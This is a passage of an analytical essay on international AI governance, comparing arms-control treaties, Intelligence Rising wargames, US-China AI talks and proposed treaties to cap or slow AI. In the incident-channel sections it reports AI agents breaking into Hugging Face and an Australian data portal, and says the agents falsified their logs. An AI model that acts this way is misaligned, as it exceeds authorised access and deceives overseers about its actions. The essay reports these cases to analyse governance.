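The breach therefore went unproven for 14 years after the convention took effect. With the payoffs and the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a state that hides its cheating for 14 years gets a payoff of about 41, compared with 30 for keeping the agreement.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts the ban on biological weapons among the successes of arms control, but warns that even the best prohibitions have not restrained rogue regimes or terrorists. That warning is too mild, because the worst known violator of the ban was the Soviet Union, a superpower and one of the treaty's three official custodians.

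The United States seems to have complied with the Biological Weapons Convention, but it had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that they would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching cheats. This trade-off between transparency and security is common. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since 1945 with verification requirements, one on chemical weapons and a now-abandoned one on conventional forces in Europe.

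### Penalties for outsiders and a cheap substitute

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The first version required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996. Every UN member has joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty bans.

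The Montreal Protocol combined penalties with rewards. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so an outsider lost suppliers and customers. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer members paid for their new equipment.

However, these measures had to overcome unusually weak incentives to free-ride. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at the time that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Even if no other country had acted, the American benefits would have exceeded $1.3 trillion, more than 60 times the cost. The United States therefore had no reason to free-ride, unlike the powers in Barrett's model. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, also expected to sell the substitutes.

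The AI equivalent would be a safe way to build advanced systems that was almost as fast and profitable as the dangerous way. Researchers have not yet found one, but if they did, a treaty would be much easier to sustain.

The protocol also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The six years before the rise was reported did limited damage because the factories were making cheap insulating foam, which gave China no power over other countries. Wind also carried the gas abroad, where scientists could measure it without China's permission, but nothing similar would reveal an illegal training run.

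### Two nuclear powers and a growing third

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972 and checked each other's compliance by satellite. Later treaties added inspections on the ground. New START, the last of these treaties, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* lists the treaty's main checks as 18 inspections a year and an exchange of data every six months.

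These treaties lasted through many crises. ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* (2026) quotes an advocacy group, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which says diplomacy between Washington and Moscow helped cut the world's nuclear arsenal by more than 80% from its Cold War peak. Much of that reduction was presumably due to the end of the Cold War, which left both sides with weapons they no longer wanted.

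New START's limits outlasted its inspections, which stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but promised to respect the limits. It seems largely to have done so, although the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Each side could monitor the other by satellite and could load more warheads onto its existing missiles if the other did, so the agreement was close to self-enforcing, at least for a while.

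In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's caps for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires", the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

The Trump administration says that future arms control is impossible without China, which has never accepted a limit on its strategic nuclear weapons. China refuses to negotiate because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026). When those two countries signed New START, they could ignore China's roughly 240 warheads. By 2024 China had about 600, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000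 by 2030.

A third country's arsenal can make it impossible for two others to agree on limits. Suppose the United States wants as many deployed warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If Russia has 1,550 and China has 500, the United States wants 2,050. Russia then wants 2,050 too, so the United States wants 2,550, and so on. No pair of limits satisfies both countries unless China has no deployed warheads.

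Bringing China into the treaty doesn't remove the difficulty. Equal caps would encourage China to build up to the American level, and unequal ones would give it the same grievance Japan had. The United States could also decide it doesn't need to match both rivals at once, since a few hundred surviving warheads would deter either.

China's growth probably only partly explains the end of New START. It helps explain why Washington was in no hurry to save the caps, but not why Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, which had much more to do with Ukraine. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, warned Congress that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if both now expanded their arsenals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cites reports that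 the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but describes both as seemingly ready to deploy more weapons.

### What happens when people act out an AI race

Great powers have not yet negotiated serious limits on transformative AI, but players have done so many times in Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players.

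Each turn covers two years. The teams choose policies and divide their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. If the teams agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, the facilitator may ask each team privately whether it will comply. Cheating is easier if the teams have put little work into verification.

Such agreements formed in only a few games (Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count), and usually at least one team defected. The defector tended to have a lot of AI research capacity. Many negotiations began only when advanced AI was close, and under that pressure the teams usually failed to find terms that suited both states. Agreements they drafted in a hurry often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict in the last minutes of the game.

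In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing, much as the theory of preventive war predicts. Players also constantly stole models and research secrets. No team delayed the release of the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The better outcomes came from early cooperation between the states or a pause before that stage.

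After years of running these exercises, the facilitators concluded that a good outcome often requires the two states to guarantee each other's independence and form of government before either has the most advanced AI. They also admit that they don't know what would stop the winner from breaking its guarantee, which is another example of the commitment problem.

These findings depend heavily on the format of the games. Players know that the session will end that day, so late betrayals may result as much from the known last round as from AI. Asking each team in private whether it wants to cheat may also suggest cheating to teams that had not considered it.

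Another problem is that most sessions took place in Britain or the United States, and many participants worked on AI or were training to. The facilitators found that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. They report that the Chinese team tends to be more consistent and careful about safety than the American one, but this reflects what mostly Western players believe about China. The three facilitators also designed the game, judged the moves and co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

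Even a careful count of broken agreements would leave the probability of betrayal very uncertain. Suppose 5 of the 43 games produced an agreement and someone broke 4 of them. If those five were a random sample, the true rate of betrayal could still be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The game also has only two states, so it can't test free-riding among several powers. Early versions had extra teams, but those without advanced AI had few options and little influence. A team in charge of the Dutch or Taiwanese chip industry might have had more influence.

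The games are better at revealing moves that treaty designers might overlook. The constant theft in these games is a good example, since an agreement that divides AI research between two states is worth little if either can steal the results. A game can show that such a move is tempting, but not how often real governments would make it.

### Why the signed treaties may mislead

The table compares the five historical cases.

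| Case | Checks | Penalty for cheats or outsiders | Reward for reluctant powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Visible shipyards, no inspectors | Rivals could build too | A freeze on Pacific bases | Mostly kept until Japan left in 1936 |
| Baruch Plan | International ownership and inspection | Punishment without a veto | Peaceful atomic energy | Never adopted |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Help with peaceful biology | In force, but the Soviet Union cheated for years |
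| Montreal Protocol | Reports and air samples | Loss of trade | Money and extra time | In force and widely kept |
| New START | Satellites, data and, until 2020, inspections | The rival could add warheads | Equal caps | Expired in 2026 |

In the arms treaties that took effect, the only real penalty for a violation was that rivals could arm too. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* likewise observes that states mostly enforce arms control through reciprocity. Collective trade penalties worked only in the Montreal Protocol, where no great power's security was at stake.

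Five famous cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the agreements that exist are a biased sample because governments tend to sign what they already intend to do. Suppose governments consider 100 possible limits, 60 easy to keep and 40 hard to keep, and would keep 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If they sign 50 of the easy limits and 5 of the hard ones, they will keep about 89% of what they sign. Someone who looked only at signed treaties would think that governments nearly always keep their word, and would greatly overestimate their chance of keeping a hard limit on AI.

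Several of the cases show signs of this bias. In 1921 voters in the United States and Europe were already tired of military spending, and according to the U.S. Navy's own history, President Harding saw a chance to win support by championing a popular cause. The United States had given up biological weapons before it signed the convention against them, and it had good reason to cut CFCs on its own. How much an agreement changes its members' behavior matters at least as much as how well they comply.

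But arms treaties tend to exist where rivalry is strong, so their failures may make cooperation look harder than it generally is. The United States and Canada don't negotiate missile treaties with each other, because neither is tempted to make threats. The Washington treaty is still encouraging, because it made three navies scrap ships they had already paid for or started.

AI differs from the historical technologies in ways that mostly make an agreement harder. The first difference is that AI advances faster. Two years' notice of withdrawal was useful when a battleship took three years or more to build, but Chinese AI models lag American ones by less than eight months on average. A government that expected AI to become decisive within a year would probably not wait out a two-year notice period.

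Another difference is that navies owned their battleships, so a government could order its admirals to scrap them, while private companies own most of the leading AI models and earn large revenues from them. Governments can regulate these companies, but first they have to overcome the companies' lobbying. An agreement that bans a company's main product would also leave it with no substitute to sell, whereas DuPont had one.

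How easily countries can detect violations of an AI agreement depends on what it limits. The largest data centres are about as hard to hide as a shipyard. Research on algorithms is easier to hide and is closer to work in a biological laboratory. For well over a decade, the Soviet Union concealed a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers.

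## Limited AI agreements already made

The United States and China have made several small agreements about AI since 2023, and neither government is known to have broken one. That is weak evidence that they would keep a larger agreement, because the small ones require very little.

### What good compliance can hide

By the early 1990s, a group of political scientists and lawyers had found that states usually keep their treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration or sudden social change, and recommended helping states comply with advice and money rather than punishing them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed that states usually comply but did not accept the recommendation.

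They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She compares the number of mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, with the number in a district that has cut nothing. Both orchestras make very few, so she concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money. But her orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and few will spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may partly reflect which treaties they chose.

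Downs and colleagues measure the difficulty of a treaty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need more punishment to sustain them, because the gain from cheating grows faster with depth than the gain from complying. In their example, two countries with a discount factor of 0.95 would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but no length of punishment can sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

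The history of arms control partly fits this pattern. The American-Soviet agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly its existing level, and its successor would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50% to 70%. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as their commitments grew deeper. They authorised sanctions only once under the old world trade rules. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, authorises retaliation unless every member objects.

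The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. Some deep arms cuts, such as the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles, also had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts of that period may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was collapsing. This reply is more convincing for the treaties of 1990 and 1991 than for the 1987 ban, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union ended. Their argument also applies only where a state could gain by cheating. A shallow agreement can be enough if both sides only want to avoid a collision.

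### Human control of nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese government saw the talks mainly as a way to steady overall relations with the US, while the American government treated them as a specialised discussion of security risks.

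In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two leaders, but it required very little change from either country. The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and no government was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. The statement also doesn't cover the more likely danger that a president with ten minutes to decide relies on an AI system's warning of an attack, because a human would still control that decision.

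The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American government in January 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* offers one reason such talks are fragile. Without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

### The September announcements

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At their next summit, in Washington in late September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

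| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text still called it AI. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that Trump uses the new term for AI in general. But if the term is read literally, an "SI incident" would have to involve a system far more capable than people, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could say that it involved no such system.

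Both texts commit the governments to talk but don't limit what they may build. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its text a few hours later, but that description is still fair.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

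- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These rules are very different. If a general orders an attack and a thousand drones then choose their own targets, the third rule permits it because a human launched the operation. The first forbids it unless a human also takes part in each drone's decision.

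No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, relayed in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times. This is broader than Bessent's version because it isn't limited to military uses, but it describes what Xi thinks the countries should do, not what they have agreed to do. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds that both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. The American government had not published its own account by then.

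By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the understanding requires almost no change in behavior. The Pentagon adopted a rule on human judgment over the use of force in 2012, and no army wants to lose control of a major operation. Limiting how far commanders may rely on a machine's advice would be harder. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under pressure could come to depend on the AI's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. A deep agreement would have to include a rule that made officers take minutes to decide, and an army that expected its rival to decide in seconds would gain a lot by breaking it.

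Relations have since cooled, partly because of new American restrictions on China's access to chips. On 1 December China accused the United States of "smearing" its business environment, after American agencies warned companies about growing risks there. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Trump and Xi are still expected to meet later in the month at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs appear to be the main business left for that meeting.

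### What nobody has defined

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent still described the incident channel as something the two countries planned to establish, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Neither government appears to have published rules for it since.

**What counts as an incident?** Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" includes a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.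 Triolo's threshold would produce many more reports than Chan's, many of them about trivial events.

Triolo thinks the channel would need technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, another Brookings researcher, argues that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly, but a technical office may be too junior to ensure that.

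A government can only tell another government about AI incidents it knows of. Triolo points out that the United States and China would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents to them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, for example, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to the account OpenAI published in August, the company did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government would have had nothing to report to China for a week.

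In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposes a fuller arrangement in which officials would agree on definitions, routinely share information, set procedures for notifying each other, and jointly review each incident. So far the U.S. and Chinese governments have announced a channel and a dialogue but have yet to negotiate the rest.

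### Why both sides might use the channel

A power whose AI system accidentally damages a rival has a strong reason to say so, because the rival may otherwise take the accident for an attack. Scholars in both countries have raised this danger. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like an attack.

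Suppose retaliation after an accident would lower the responsible power's payoff by 10, and reporting the accident would reveal secrets worth 1. If the power stays silent, it faces a 30% chance of retaliation, for an expected loss of 3. If it reports, the chance falls to 5% and the expected loss to 1.5, including the secrets. It therefore reports at once, even if the two powers will never deal with each other again and nobody would punish its silence. An agreement to report such accidents is self-enforcing without a grim trigger.

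But a power has this incentive to report an accident only if its rival is likely to notice and trace it. If staying silent carried less than a 15% chance of retaliation, the power would do better to say nothing. A channel can therefore be useful in a crisis but reveal little about the near misses that both sides most need to learn from.

The rival also has to believe the message. Suppose hospital systems fail and the victim sees a 30% chance that this was an attack. It expects the other power to report a real accident 90% of the time. If an attacker would always claim to have had an accident, such a claim raises the victim's estimate slightly, to 32%. If the victim can check the claim against computer logs, and a false claim would pass only a fifth of the time, a claim that passes lowers the estimate to 9%. The channel therefore needs to carry evidence as well as messages. Even logs may not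 be enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly falsified theirs.

### The silence of 2022

Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended its military hotline with the United States and held large exercises around the island. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to reopen the hotline, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a *South China Morning Post* report.

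In February 2023, while the channel was suspended, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing called it a civilian airship blown off course, and Washington called it a spying device. Hotlines exist to settle this kind of dispute over accident or intent, but the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot the balloon down.

Closing a channel is an easy and visible form of protest. If there is a 2% chance each month of an accident in which the channel would prevent a loss of 10 units, keeping it open is worth 0.2 units a month. A government that values the protest at 0.5 units will close the channel. The chance of an accident rises in a crisis, but so does the value of a protest. Some Western analysts also think Beijing sees hotlines as a safety net that encourages American forces to take risks near China. If so, Beijing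 has another reason to close them.

The incident channel for AI might work better if the two governments kept it separate from their militaries and staffed it with technicians. Triolo thinks it could remain useful during periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. The two militaries have also begun to repair their own contacts. A working group on crisis communication met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November, though the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. A leader could still order everyone to stop answering. Designers can at most make silence less rewarding, for example by letting routine messages continue automatically.

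### Summits and the United Nations

More governments take part in the multilateral talks, but the resulting agreements require even less of them. At Bletchley Park in Britain, in November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, which contained no binding rules, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

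In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. The dialogue first met in Geneva in the summer of 2026, with all 193 member states invited and the panel's first report to consider. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) compares that meeting with a G7 summit in France, where AI executives joined the leaders, and China's AI conference in Shanghai. At the Shanghai conference in July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Asia Times.

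On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, Interfax-Ukraine reported. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful watching. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's position with Xi's call to keep AI under human control.

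Xi can state a preference for coordination more easily than he can act on it. International rules that slowed frontier AI development would hold back the leading American companies more than the Chinese companies behind them. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' trained models and training methods. If so, both governments would refuse an enforceable agreement, and Beijing can call for cooperation knowing that Washington will turn it down first.

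The UN panel could still be useful. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is assign different payoffs to the same choices, and a trusted scientific body might bring their beliefs closer together. The panel would also give some voice to countries outside the bilateral arrangements. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal, a US-China hotline would not have helped Australia. Five powers would need ten direct lines to connect every pair, so a shared system for reporting incidents makes more sense as the number of powers grows.

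### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that governments will agree on durable rules until a crisis makes inaction politically more damaging than coordination. It cites several obstacles. The American government does not want to restrain companies that lead the world, and can regulate them at home if it changes its mind. Smaller countries want access to American or Chinese technology more than they want strict rules. International bodies cannot force states to comply, and those that work by consensus tend to settle for what the least willing member will accept. Private companies know far more about their systems than any regulator does. Governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, so they struggle to agree on when a danger has become serious.

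History offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments including the Soviet one adopted a convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross borders. Reporting nuclear weapons accidents remained voluntary.

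Both of these agreements were shallow, and a crisis doesn't always lead to even a shallow agreement. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. The American and Chinese governments blamed each other, and the United States later left the organisation. Its remaining members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025 that leaves nearly all decisions to national governments.

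This year's accidents may have been a small version of the crisis that Chatham House has in mind. The incident channel was agreed in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to talk about AI, so the attack can only partly explain the channel. The Centre for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) also cites the attack as a reason to keep talking, but warns that strategic competition could overshadow the talks.

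Waiting is also riskier with AI than with reactors. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing has to begin before safety has fallen far behind. The first serious crisis might come too late, or might itself be the catastrophe. Even a milder crisis would leave little time to draft a treaty, and hurried agreements often collapsed in the Intelligence Rising games. If leaders will agree only after a crisis, as the crisis-first argument predicts, officials should still prepare definitions, inspection methods and draft texts now, so that leaders have something to sign when they are willing.

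### First steps or substitutes

Many specialists hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones. Sisson told VOA that even a modest result could be a foundation for later cooperation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the present relationship allows. He still sees some value in talks that build confidence.

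The world trade system deepened this way over half a century, and its enforcement grew along with its commitments. The Montreal Protocol also deepened, and it had trade penalties from the beginning. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable enforcement, and the attempt to add inspections to it failed in 2001. On this evidence, a shallow agreement is unlikely to deepen through goodwill alone.

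Complying with an easy promise also builds very little trust. Suppose one power thinks its rival is 50% likely to be trustworthy. A trustworthy rival would keep a shallow agreement in 99% of years and an untrustworthy one in 95%, since neither gains much by breaking it. A year of compliance would then raise the first power's trust from 50% to only 51%. If a trustworthy rival would keep a deeper, more demanding agreement in 95% of years and an untrustworthy one in only 30%, a year of compliance would raise trust to 76%. Reaching the 80% that restraint required in the more dangerous of the earlier assurance games would take 34 years of compliance with the shallow agreement or two years with the deep one.

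Shallow agreements can also replace deeper ones by giving leaders a success to announce. Bessent presented the understanding on military AI as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, although nobody has written it down. A government under pressure to act can point to such an understanding and do nothing more. There is little sign that this has happened yet, because there was no deeper agreement to displace. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

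Small agreements are better judged by whether they create something a larger agreement would need. The pledges on human control do not, but an incident channel could if it led both governments to require reports from their companies, agree on what counts as an incident, and employ people who know their counterparts by name. Inspectors under a future treaty would need all of these. The channel is a less impressive promise than the pledges, but it is more likely to lead to a larger agreement if the governments build it.

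## Proposed treaties to slow or cap AI development

No government has adopted a deep agreement on AI, but two detailed designs show what one could contain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would halt advances in the most capable AI until researchers can make it safe. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan in July 2026 that would let AI advance in public view and delay superintelligence until 2040.

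### A cap on training

Scher and colleagues think the halt proposed in their MIRI draft could last decades, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the coalition's technical body.

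The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of calculations it takes, known as floating-point operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and only listed methods may be used |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
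| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Forbidden |

The cap is lower than the amount of computation used to train some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep running models they had trained before the treaty.

Within 120 days, owners would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared site that inspectors can enter. They would still own the chips. The rule would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could also limit yearly production to prevent members from stockpiling chips and then leaving.

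The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory.

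States that stayed out of the treaty could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the project. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

Scher and colleagues outline a gradual, six-stage route to such a treaty. The first stage includes a pledge never to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing have not announced this pledge, but the incident channel they announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

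### A slowdown until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario in which the AI Futures Project recommends, year by year, what governments should do. The group says it is not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it on 9 July. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was widely read and ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a plan in which countries first declare their computing power and pause all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. The pause cannot last too long, because the risk that someone secretly builds superintelligence grows over time.

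Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, and American and Chinese auditors would inspect sites in each other's countries. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that these audited "white sites" would hold at least 98.5% of all AI chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, says countries could declare about 99% of them, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with him.

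AI would still advance very quickly by ordinary standards. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short outline of the plan, capabilities grow rapidly in the early 2030s, and development then pauses at the level of a human genius while researchers work on safety. After that, companies deploy millions of such systems. The interview summary describes economic growth as "roughly doubling every year", which presumably means output doubles, and forecasts that only 8% of Americans will be in paid work by the mid-2030s. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, governments would control the pace partly by auctioning permits for new computing power and robots.

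The checks themselves would be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published the interview, report a hardware cost of less than $10 billion, plus 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for one that costs $10 billion. The larger loss would be the benefits that faster development would have brought if it had gone well.

Under the plan, other states are expected to follow the two leaders. Published research would make it easier for those states' companies to catch up, so joining could bring them closer to the frontier than staying out would.

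Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who proposed the agreement individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that their analysis finds a roughly 48% chance that it would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2% to 8% chance that governments make the agreement and it lasts a decade without serious impairment.

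### Why either power would sign

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up the American lead. The lead would not vanish at once, because American companies could keep selling their existing models, but it could no longer grow. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is a good reason not to stop alone, but it does not give a government that expects to win the race a reason to stop even if others do. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. In November 2026 President Trump was still rejecting international regulation of AI.

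China would get more from the draft. It would have the same veto as the United States, and the American lead would stop growing. The draft also makes approval the default for sales of AI chips between members, which would be hard to reconcile with the export controls Washington has built up since 2022. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need American consent.

Plan A requires a smaller economic sacrifice, since companies could keep building and selling better AI, but American companies would have to publish the algorithms that help keep them ahead. Friedman's objection applies here, because inspectors may be able to count every chip without settling who keeps the lead. He also argues that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. One Astral Codex Ten reader asks which president could make such a deal, and suggests that it would have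 to be a right-wing one with firm support, as only Nixon could have opened relations with China.

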